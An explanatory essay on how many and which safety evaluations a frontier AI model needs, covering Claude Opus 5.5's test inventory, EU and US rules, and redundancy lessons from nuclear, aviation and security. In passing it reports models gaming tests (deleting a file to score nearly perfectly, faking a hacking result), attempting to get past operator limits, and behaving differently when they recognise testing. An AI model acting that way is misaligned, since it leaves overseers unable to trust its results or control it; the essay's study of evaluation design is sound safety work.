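# Choosing a minimal sufficient set of evaluations for frontier AI

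## Who evaluates a frontier model, when, and what the rules require

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write software, answer scientific questions and work for hours on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities can do damage. A model might help someone make a weapon, break into a computer system it was never told to access, or obey malicious instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page. Developers, governments, non-profit groups and customers therefore test these models. Nobody can test for everything, and every test takes staff time and computing power and causes delay. The practical problem is deciding how much testing is enough, who should do it, and when.

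People who work on the problem favor roughly four approaches. Some want several independent evaluators whose tests overlap, so that one catches what another misses. Some want fewer tests, each with a single owner who is accountable for it. Others would place outside assessors inside the company while it is still building the model. Still others would shift more of the effort to after release, when real use reveals how the model behaves. All four approaches start from what developers already do and what the law already requires of them.

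### The terms

An *evaluation* is a planned attempt to find out what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does in use. This broad definition covers virology quizzes, simulated hacking exercises, monitoring of a model in use, and audits of the filters around it. An evaluation is *internal* when the developer's own staff run it, as when Anthropic runs its own hacking tests on a new Claude model. It is *external* when it is run by a body the developer neither owns nor governs, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute. An evaluation counts as external regardless of whether the evaluator is paid or how much access it has, though both can affect the evaluator's independence in practice.

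*Ex-ante* evaluation happens before a model is released to outside users, for example in an exercise where testers play attackers a month before launch. *Ex-post* evaluation happens after release, for example in a study of misuse among paying customers.

A *failure mode* is a distinct way in which a system, its safeguards or its operation can lead to harm. For example, a model might give a novice effective help with a pathogen, or the filter that blocks such help might fail when the request is in Welsh. A test that reveals the first failure can easily miss the second.

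A *sufficient set* is a group of evaluations that together keep the chance of missing each listed failure mode within a stated limit. Suppose a developer lists the two failure modes above and will tolerate at most a 10% chance of missing each one if it is present. One test misses the pathogen problem 5% of the time, and another misses the filter problem 8% of the time (the numbers are invented), so the two tests form a sufficient set. A *minimal set* is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any evaluation were removed. The two tests are also a minimal set, because dropping either would leave one failure mode untested. If the developer added a second test of the filter, the set would no longer be minimal, though it would still be sufficient.

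A set of evaluations is sufficient in this sense only relative to a list of failure modes. No limit applies to a failure mode missing from the list, so a model can pass everything on the list and still fail in some other way. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from the institute's first year or so of testing, similarly warns that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. A minimal set is also not necessarily the cheapest, since one minimal set can cost ten times as much as another. Nobody appears to have published a derivation of a minimal sufficient set for a frontier model, so the definitions of both terms are working definitions.

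The word "evaluation" may confuse readers who go on to the wider literature, where it can mean something other than testing a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standards and divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In that scheme, "risk evaluation" means deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Testing a model is part of analysis, the step before, and listing what could go wrong is part of identification, which comes earlier still.

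### Who and when

Crossing the two distinctions gives four cells.

| | Ex-ante (before release) | Ex-post (after release) |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal** | The developer runs hacking tests on an unreleased model | The developer searches its usage records for misuse |
| **External** | A government institute tests the model through early access | Independent researchers probe the public version |

The ex-ante column is too coarse because it combines three periods with different risks. During training, the model is still changing, and a bad result can stop or redirect the run. During internal use, before any customer has the model, staff work with it, often as an agent that writes and runs code on company systems. In the last weeks before release, the developer decides which safeguards to ship, and this is when outsiders usually evaluate the model.

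Internal use deserves its own line because some failures may be more dangerous there than in customers' use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment, automated monitoring of training and internal use, and sandboxes (sealed computing environments) for both. It also claims that the kinds of misalignment it considers, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, are less likely to lead to catastrophe through customers' use than through the company's own. If Anthropic is right, testing that begins a month before launch misses the more dangerous period, at least for this kind of failure.

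The ex-post column covers new tests as well as monitoring. The AI Security Institute lists events that should trigger retesting of a model already on the market. The developer may connect the model to new tools such as web search, increase the amount of text it can take in at once, or let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Someone outside the company may also publish a new way around the safeguards, which makes the old test results out of date even though the model hasn't changed.

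### One model's inventory: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 along with a system card, the document in which a developer describes the tests it ran on a new model and their results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 opens with a long list of internal evaluations. Some belong to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for matching protections to the level of danger. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic concluded that the model has capabilities relevant to making known weapons but not novel ones. On AI research and development, it found no sustained doubling of its own pace of work that it could attribute to AI. In cybersecurity, the model matched or beat its two comparison models on every internal test in the card. When Anthropic ran the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get, the model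 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. Safeguards that fail to make up for this would be a separate failure mode, which needs a separate test.

The main test of Claude Opus 5.5's tendencies, as opposed to its abilities, was an automated behavioural audit, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) puts at about 2,000 scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the audit the company's most comprehensive alignment test and reports the best scores of any model so far. Other tests checked whether the model would try to get past limits set by its operators. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Opus 5.5 tried about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic described every attempt as low in severity and self-reported.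 All of these favourable results come from Anthropic itself.

External evaluations were narrower. The launch announcement names two external evaluators, METR and Frontier Design. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, published the terms of its work. METR (2026) had access through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model from software) for ten business days and ran five tasks, including a race to train a small language model on a tight budget. It examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already been doing so during the model's development. It did not set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, and it did not assess alignment. The agreement was unpaid. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the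 final text.

Two parties examined much the same claim about AI research, and Anthropic reports that external testing agreed with its own finding. METR did not examine alignment, so it provides no second opinion on that topic.

Customers were another group of outside testers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* product page, Zapier, which sells workflow automation, ran its own benchmark on the model during early access. Zapier counted each intervention by the safeguards as a failure, which makes sense for a buyer who wants tasks done but is nearly the opposite of what a safety tester would want to count. Early access also blurs the line between ex-ante and ex-post evaluation, because outside users are already using the model but the public cannot yet sign up. The table below lists early-access tests as pre-release.

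| Stage | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Monitoring and sandboxes, under company-wide procedures | None identified |
| Internal use | Review before internal deployment; monitoring of staff use, under the same procedures | None identified for this model |
| Weeks before release | Weapons, AI research, cyber, harmful requests, agent safety, prompt injection, behavioural audit | METR (AI research only); Frontier Design; Zapier and other early customers (usefulness at work) |
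| After release | Filters on cyber and biology requests; a classifier that screens coding agents' actions | Open to anyone with an account |

The first two internal cells rest on weaker evidence than the third. They come from the August *Risk Report*, which predates Opus 5.5, and they describe how Anthropic handles its models in general. The Opus 5.5 card relies on that report for its conclusion about misalignment. The cell for external evaluation of internal use is empty. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two rounds of risk assessment exercises in 2026, one in February and March and one from August to October. Its guidance covers the right subject for that cell, including internal incidents and whether a developer's own agents could get away with serious harm, but it is not a test of Opus 5.5.

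The bottom row has little in it because a card published on launch day cannot contain evidence about use after launch. Filters and classifiers are safeguards, and they serve as evaluations only when someone counts what they caught and estimates what they missed. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic acknowledges current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure before deployment. Anthropic's ratings also change. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company recalled rating the alignment risk of an earlier model, Fable 5, as "very low". In the September card, the overall rating was "low". The two ratings do not cover exactly the same thing, so one should not read much into the difference, but a rating that can change in two months needs to be revisited.

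The evaluators named in the external row can also do very different amounts of work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can give or withhold: access to the model, information about it, and time. With the shallowest access, which the paper calls black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers. With the deepest, they can inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. Shallow access raises the risk that evaluators miss a dangerous capability (a false negative), while deep access raises the risk of leaks and takes up more of the developer's staff time.

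Time has often been the most limited of the three. Charnock and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute and Apollo, another outside evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken too long, according to miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, more time than Apollo or the Institute had with Sonnet 4.5. That fits the middle of the three tiers the Institute uses for its own testing. The light tier is automated and takes one to two weeks with reporting. The standard tier adds manual attempts to draw out what the model can do, over one to two weeks. The top tier, which includes full expert attack exercises and sometimes trials with human volunteers, can take several weeks and would not fit in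 ten business days.

### What the rules require

Rules fix part of the evaluation set in advance, because a developer cannot leave out an evaluation that the law requires, even if it reveals little.

The European Union goes furthest on external evaluation, with two layers of rules. The first is the AI Act, which applies to any company that places a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" on the EU market, a category that includes frontier models. The company must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and track and report serious incidents. The Act does not require an external evaluator.

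The second layer is the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which Anthropic has signed. Signatories can use the Code as a recognised way to show that they meet the Act, while other companies must show this another way. Under the Code, signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, including during training, and a full assessment before the model goes on the market. For the full assessment, both the developer's staff and independent external evaluators must test the model. After release, signatories must carry out post-market monitoring, for example by collecting user feedback and incident reports or running bug bounties, and must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model.

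A signatory may skip external evaluation before release in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed the full assessment, which roughly means that it opens no new routes to harm and scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks. This exemption also covers outsiders' access after release. The second is when the signatory searched early and in good faith but found no qualified evaluators. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

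The first exemption applies to each risk separately. Opus 5.5 can illustrate this, though Anthropic is not known to have invoked the exemption. The card describes the model as only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological weapons, so a developer could at least begin to argue for the exemption there. The argument looks much harder in cybersecurity, where the model met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every reported test. External evaluation under the Code can therefore shrink to the risks on which a model has changed. This saves effort if the earlier model was tested well, but it also carries any gaps in the earlier testing over to the next model.

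The Code is also vague about quality, calling for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues criticize this gap and offer their access levels as a way to fill it. The Code is more specific about time. miclchen quotes an appendix under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". METR had half that for its capability tests. This doesn't prove a breach, because "most" allows exceptions and a test of one narrow subject may need less time. But it does show that a developer can nominally cover external evaluation while giving evaluators much less time than the Code treats as normal.

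Binding rules in the United States mostly concern disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, though the law does not require their involvement. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which few other rules cover, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53 but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

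Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An audit by an outside party belongs in the external row, but a yearly schedule isn't tied to model releases. An auditor who comes each December would examine a model launched in January after eleven months of use, and may examine another a month before its launch.

Two Californian bills from 2025 would not require anyone to evaluate a frontier model, even if they became law. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer with a certificate would gain a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors with rules for their conduct, which would make external evaluations more trustworthy.

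President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it that month as a promise by the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor of a company's controls may also never work with a model directly, since it can check that the developer ran its tests without rerunning them.

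| Rule | Cells it fills | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Internal, before release; incident reports after | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Internal, from training onwards; external, before and after release, with exemptions | Only companies that sign |
| California SB 53 | Internal, covering internal use, release and later incidents; external, disclosure only | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to those of SB 53 | From January 2027 |
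| Illinois SB 315 | External, once a year | Not before 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None | They would not oblige developers to commission an evaluation |
| White House Accord | An external auditor, at no clear stage | No |

The minimum requirements in the middle column are uneven. Nearly every developer that sells in Europe must evaluate its models internally before release, and incident reporting after release is required almost as widely. The requirement for external evaluation before release comes almost entirely from the Code, so it depends on whether the developer has signed and whether either of two exemptions applies. No rule here clearly requires external evaluation during training or internal use, and those two cells were also empty for Opus 5.5.

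A developer that has met the legal minimum still has most of its choices to make. It could pay for a second outside test of alignment, give outside evaluators access months earlier, or move money from the last weeks before launch to the first months after. It could also stop running some voluntary tests if it decides they reveal nothing that its other tests would miss.

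## The case for overlapping, independent evaluations

Anthropic ran an alignment audit of about 2,000 scenarios on Claude Opus 5.5. People who favour overlapping evaluations would still want someone else to run another audit, because they think any single test of a model is unreliable and nobody can tell from the result alone whether the test went wrong.

There is plenty of evidence that tests can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), written by evaluation developers at Pattern Labs, gives examples of both. Testers often cut a model off from the internet for safety, so it may fail a hacking task that it could complete for a real attacker with internet access. Pass-or-fail scoring gives zero to a model that completes nine-tenths of a task, even if a human attacker could easily do the rest. Other tests overstate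 a model's abilities. One model appeared to solve a hacking exercise by writing out a command and its correct output, which it had apparently memorised in training, without running anything. Another model, which had to produce text identical to a certain file, deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and got a nearly perfect score.

Attack exercises by human experts (red-teaming) have other weaknesses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use. Teams with little time or access often miss bugs, so finding nothing does not show that the risk is low. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and behave differently. A different kind of test will have weaknesses too, but if they differ from those of red-teaming,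 it will catch some of what red-teaming misses.

### Defence in depth

Safety engineers call this strategy *defence in depth*, a term taken from the military. In the First World War, the French and German armies dug systems of connected trenches behind the front line, so that an enemy who broke through the first trench ran into the next. According to *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, the idea entered nuclear engineering at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington. Engineers there set up "lines of defense", including trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. They also had a second backup shutdown system, which would have destroyed the reactor to save the people running it.

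In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, published a study of how bad a reactor accident could get. According to the study, a destroyed core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached" (quoted in NRC, 2016). The term "defense in depth" seems to have appeared a year later, at Hanford, and the commission's chairman applied it to civilian reactors in 1965.

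The standard modern account is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), which sets out five levels. Conservative design prevents faults. If a fault occurs, control systems detect it and bring the plant back to normal. If those systems fail, dedicated safety systems handle the accidents the designers planned for, and accident management limits the ones they didn't. Emergency response outside the plant protects people if radioactive material escapes. The agency calls the independence of these levels "a key element". It also forbids continuing to run the plant without one level on the grounds that the others are still there.

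A minimal set of evaluations has the same problem, because losing any one of them makes the set insufficient. If a minimal set for Claude Opus 4.6 had included the formal assessment that Apollo never gave, the remaining tests would not have been sufficient. A developer that expects some evaluators to drop out has a reason to add overlapping evaluations to the minimal set.

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, recommended defence in depth for frontier AI. They observed that fields that use it tend to have damaging failures, complicated systems and threats that are hard to predict, and thought AI had all three. Their main example is from January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety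 mechanisms and the break-up of the plane disabled two others, but the fourth prevented a detonation.

Ee and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on one layer or even a handful. Counting layers can also mislead, since in this case a single accident disabled three of the four at once.

The *International AI Safety Report* applies the idea to safeguards. An update to the 2025 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes four layers: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters around the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's own ability to resist harm and recover from it. It depicts them as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. The 2026 edition compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together stop many infections although none stops them all. It adds that the approach may do less against systemic risks,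 such as AI's effects on jobs.

The argument for layering safeguards needs another step before it applies to evaluations because, unlike a vaccine, an evaluation protects nobody until someone acts on the result. Even if three evaluators found the same fault, the company could still release the model. Bengio and colleagues also support overlapping evaluations less strongly than layered safeguards. They report that risk analysis is often thought more likely to find risks when it includes independent review and expertise from several fields, and that outside red teams, despite their limited access, can find things others miss.

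### What a second test buys, and what it costs

Suppose a model has a particular failure mode. Test A would reveal it 70% of the time and test B 60% of the time, so their miss probabilities are 30% and 40%. Suppose also that the tests are independent, which means that when A misses the failure, B is no more likely to miss it than usual. The chance that both miss it is then the product of the two miss probabilities:

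0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12

Together the tests miss the failure 12% of the time, much less often than either does alone. The same rule works for any number of independent tests, so a third test that misses half of all failures would bring the figure down to 6%. The approach appeals to people who doubt that anyone can build an excellent test, because a few mediocre ones can together catch as many failures if they are independent.

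Tests also raise false alarms, as when a model passes a hacking exercise from memory and seems more dangerous than it is. Suppose each test independently raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models, and any alarm stops a release. With two tests, a sound model avoids a false alarm on both 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the time, so 19% of sound models are stopped, nearly twice as many as with one test. With seven tests, the developer would stop more than half of its sound models.

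The developer could instead stop a release only when both tests raise an alarm. The false alarm rate then falls to 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%, but the tests catch only 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of real failures, fewer than either test catches alone. Requiring a second test to confirm the first can therefore make a release decision less safe.

The table applies these rules to 1,000 imaginary releases, 100 of which have the failure mode. It also includes two compromises. One takes a majority vote among three tests, each as good as A. The other runs A and B and, if either raises an alarm, runs a more careful test that catches 90% of real failures and raises false alarms on 10% of sound models. All the numbers are invented, and all the tests are independent.

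| Rule for stopping a release | Faulty models missed, of 100 | Sound models stopped, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Test A raises an alarm (no other test) | 30 | 90 |
| A or B raises an alarm | 12 | 171 |
| A and B both raise an alarm | 58 | 9 |
| Two of three tests like A raise an alarm | 22 | 25 |
| A or B raises an alarm, and the careful test confirms it | 21 | 17 |

Both compromises beat test A alone on both counts. The follow-up rule does slightly better than the vote here and probably costs less, because the developer needs the careful test only after an alarm, which happens in 259 of the 1,000 releases. But the follow-up rule still misses nearly twice as many faulty models as the any-alarm rule, which matters if a miss could be catastrophic.

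The right choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Compared with using A alone, the any-alarm rule catches 18 more faulty models and stops 81 more sound ones. Leaving aside the cost of running B, the rule is worthwhile if missing a faulty model is more than 4.5 times as bad as stopping a sound one. Most people would say that helping someone make a pathogen is far more than 4.5 times as bad as a delayed launch, but they might not say the same of flattering users too much. The threshold is higher when failures are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 models had the failure mode, a miss would have to be about 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

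False alarms also do harm that the table leaves out. Under the any-alarm rule, 171 of the 259 alarms, about two in three, are false. Gekker and colleagues warn that tests which are too strict may lose people's trust, so that nobody believes them when a real danger appears. A release committee that has seen a dozen false alarms will probably examine the next alarm less carefully. If so, the real miss probability will rise above 12% even though the tests haven't changed.

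### Which tests count as separate

The chemical industry has a stricter way of counting layers, called *layer of protection analysis*. An engineer starts with an event that could lead to an accident, such as a valve sticking open about once every ten years, and lists the layers that could stop it from becoming a disaster. The engineer then multiplies the event's frequency by the chance that each layer fails when needed. If one layer fails one time in ten and another one time in a hundred, the estimate drops from one disaster every ten years to one every 10,000.

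Every layer on the list makes the plant look at least several times safer on paper, so engineers have an incentive to list as many as they can. The method therefore gives credit to a layer only if it is independent of the initial fault and of the other layers, effective (able to stop this particular accident in time), and auditable (so that someone can check that it works). An alarm and an automatic shutdown that both read the same sensor count as one layer, because a broken sensor would disable both.

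METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 shows how this could work for evaluations. An engineer might reasonably give METR some credit as a second layer on AI research, but perhaps not full credit, since its test was short and relied on Anthropic for model access. METR would get no credit on alignment, which it did not test. Zapier's early trial would get no credit for safety, since it measured usefulness.

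A developer that ran the same 500 virology questions twice would not have two independent evaluations. The second run can show that a good or bad score was luck, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. But it would not help with a wrong answer key, a missing internet connection or a question the model had seen in training, because those problems would affect both runs.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, has a similar but looser rule for safeguards. It calls for layers with partly independent observations, models and authority, and describes defence in depth as "not simple duplication". For evaluations, this might mean that two teams write their own test questions, use different methods to draw out the model's abilities, and answer to different people about what counts as a pass. Asking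 for only partial independence seems realistic, since two teams that test the same model will always have something in common. But the product rule assumes full independence, so it gives partly independent evaluations too much credit.

### What evaluation builders recommend

Gekker and colleagues, who build evaluations, recommend some overlap between the tests in a suite (a group of tests meant to inform one decision). Every test rests on assumptions about how a model will approach the task. If an assumption is wrong, a capable model may fail or a weak one may succeed, and the developer can't tell from a single score. A second test of the same skill, built on different assumptions, gives the developer a way to notice the error.

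They also warn against spending a limited budget on one excellent test, which rarely settles much, or on many poor ones, which don't settle much either. Their advice comes from experience, mostly in cybersecurity, and they say testing it experimentally would be valuable. They discuss overlap within one suite, which a single team might build. Such overlap can reveal a bad test but is less likely to reveal a bad assumption that the whole team shares.

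A second organisation might catch that. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) comes closest to asking for one. This open letter of 18 September has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It followed calls by frontier AI companies for outside evaluators to work inside them. To make such work credible, the letter says, evaluators should not be owned or governed by a frontier company, do other significant business with one, or be paid based on what they find. They should have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, with protection against retaliation. They should also be able to publish their findings after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details.

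Under the condition most relevant to overlap, each company should embed several evaluation organisations "across a range of priority risk areas". Companies should also let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. A company could arguably meet the first part by having one organisation test for biological risks, another for hacking and a third for alignment. Coverage would then be wide but without redundancy, because each failure mode would have only one outside evaluator. The second part makes more sense if some evaluators examine the same risk, since otherwise they would have little to disagree about. The signatories therefore want several independent evaluators, but do not clearly ask for two on the same risk.

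Publishing disagreements would also help outsiders tell cautious developers from careless ones. In the example with 1,000 releases, tests A and B disagree in 208 of the 259 cases where at least one raises an alarm, so the two kinds of developer would differ almost entirely in how they handle disagreements. If a developer published only its final decision, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had investigated the alarm or simply gone with the test it preferred.

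### Aviation and the limits of the calculation

Aviation regulators rely heavily on redundancy, both to make aircraft safe and to show that they are safe. According to *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration requires each safety-critical system on an airliner to run for more than a billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testing this directly would take more than 114,000 years, so manufacturers test the parts and multiply their failure probabilities. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, two that fail independently have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing. Adding the second part makes the system look 10,000 times more reliable without further testing.

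In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) accepts the use of spare engines but objects to multiplying their failure probabilities. Doing so assumes that the engines fail independently, which regulators cannot verify. They could test two parts together and count how often both fail, but joint failures should be so rare that the test would take thousands of years.

Engineers have sometimes treated failures as independent when they shared a cause. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean. The ash clogged all four engines, and they restarted only after the plane had dropped below the cloud. The industry had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat the warning signs as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down because a number was too large for it to handle. It passed control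 to an identical backup, which had already failed on the same number.

Engineers try to avoid such failures by making the backup different from the original. This helps, but Downer cites experiments in which it helped less than true independence would have. Similarly, to fly twin-engined planes across wide oceans, an airline must have different staff do the same maintenance job on each engine. The equivalent for AI would be to have different people write each test.

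The arithmetic for tests A and B depends on the same assumption. If B misses every failure that A misses, the two tests together miss 30%, the same as A alone, so B adds only cost and false alarms.

Extra parts can also cause accidents. Downer imagines a plane that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the plane has about a 2.8% chance of disaster. With four, it is far less likely to lose all its engines but has more engines that can explode, and the chance of disaster rises to about 3.9%. Boeing has used the same reasoning, with very different numbers, to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines.

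Adding an evaluator can itself cause serious harm, probably through a leak, because each evaluator with deep access to a model is another place from which a thief could take it. The political scientist Scott Sagan has also warned that people take less care when they believe someone else is checking.

Downer himself gives the best reply to his objection, which is the safety record of airliners. Airlines fly large numbers of nearly identical planes almost constantly, so many types have flown enough hours to check the regulators' predictions against what happened. The predictions held up for most modern types, so a critic of redundancy calculations has to explain why the calculations seem to work so well.

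Downer's explanation is that regulators don't really depend on them. He argues that in practice they look at how earlier planes performed and make sure the new one is very similar. Manufacturers change their designs slowly. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used both for decades. The industry also learns from its crashes. Airliners have oval windows because two Comet jets with rectangular windows broke up in 1953 and 1954, after cracks formed at the corners of the windows.

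The exception he finds is Concorde, which was new in almost every way. Only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights in 27 years and had one fatal crash, in 2000. With so few flights, that one crash makes Concorde at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. Regulators had no similar plane to compare it with, and their prediction of its reliability was wrong.

If Downer is right, the safety record of airliners is good evidence for relying on stable designs and long experience, but weak evidence for multiplying miss probabilities. Frontier AI has little design stability or operating experience. The EU Code's exemption for models similar to an earlier one resembles what aviation regulators do, but the earlier model may have been in use for only a few months, as Claude Opus 5 had been when Opus 5.5 came out. Because so many people use these models, a few months might be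 long enough to learn about common failures, but not about rare and catastrophic ones.

A developer can still benefit from using both tests A and B without proving that they are independent. If it stops the release when either test raises an alarm, and its estimate for A is right, the two tests together will miss at most 30% of failures, because B can only add to what A catches. To claim that they miss only 12%, the developer would need evidence about how often both tests miss the same failures.

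## The case for fewer evaluations, each with one owner

The case for fewer evaluations starts from the worry that adding a second test may make the first one worse. Otherwise, the second could only add to what the first catches. The people running the first test may take less care once they know about the second, the two may compete for the same few days with the model, and the second may do damage of its own. Someone who takes these worries seriously would run fewer tests, give each one enough time and staff, and make one person or organisation responsible for whatever it misses.

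This argument is a reconstruction from separate sources, and nobody writing about AI appears to hold all of it. The warning that extra checks can backfire comes from research on nuclear security. The complaints about time and computing power come from AI evaluators, most of whom would like more access rather than fewer tests. The proposals for assigning responsibility come from writers on corporate governance, who generally welcome outside testing too.

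### Three ways extra guards can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed more guards to its nuclear facilities, and experts urged Congress to add more. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. He described three ways this could happen, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes at length.

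The first is *common-mode error*. An added component can introduce a fault that disables all the others, like the exploding engine in Downer's example. Among guards, the equivalent is a traitor, and a larger force is more likely to include one.

For a frontier model, the equivalent could be a leak of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which would make the filters on the developer's own product useless. To see how this changes the arithmetic, suppose that 100 of 1,000 imaginary releases have a catastrophic fault. Each evaluator independently misses 30% of these faults, and each has a 1% chance per release of leaking the model. Suppose also that a leak is as bad as a missed fault. (All these numbers are invented.)

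| Evaluators | Faults missed | Leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| 4 | 1 | 40 | 41 |

A second evaluator is well worth having, but the developer is slightly worse off with four than with one. This result depends heavily on the leak rate. At one leak in 10,000, the total keeps falling until the sixth evaluator. Evaluators who only send the model requests and read its answers have no weights to leak. This is therefore an argument against having many evaluators with deep access, and it barely applies to other evaluators.

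Sagan called the second mechanism *social shirking*, in which people do less when they believe others will make up for it. He thought safety engineers had overlooked it because their theory of redundancy was about machine parts. Unlike machine parts, guards know about their colleagues, and evaluators usually know who else is testing a model. *Redundancy and Reliability* reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model of free-riding.

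NASA's Genesis probe crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the reviews missed the fault partly because there were so many reviewers. This is a guess, because a fault that gets past 100 careful people would probably get past one as well, and the crash alone doesn't show how careful the reviewers were.

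The third mechanism is *overcompensation*, in which people respond to added safety by taking more risk. Sagan cites research finding that child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol worried that cold weather would stop a seal in a rocket booster joint from working. Four senior managers wanted to postpone the launch until a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a second seal as a backup. The cold impaired both seals, and the shuttle exploded.

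The official inquiry instead stressed the pressure to launch on time, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed an engineering culture that accepted risks unless someone could prove they were extreme. But Sagan's reading explains why the backup seal came up just as the managers changed their minds.

The same thing could happen with a frontier model. A company's release committee might see a borderline result on its own bioweapons test and approve the release because a government institute will also test the model. The institute, with four days and limited access, might regard its work as a supplement to the company's. Each would then be relying on the other for a thorough test, and neither would have done one.

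Norman adds a fourth problem, which he considers equally important. Dedicated workers get around safety measures that stop them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. If evaluations pile up before a launch, engineers might reuse last month's results or skip the slow manual part of a test, and they might do it because they care about the work.

### How many is too many?

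In a reply published in the same issue as Sagan's article, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards are not independent machine parts and added reasons why each guard might become less effective as the force grows. Managers may make existing guards work longer hours, or hire in a hurry with weaker background checks and less training. Interviews with guards and other evidence suggested that both were happening at some American nuclear plants after 2001. But he thought Sagan's argument proved only that the number of guards needs careful thought. It did not prove that more guards would be useless, and Sagan had not claimed that it did.

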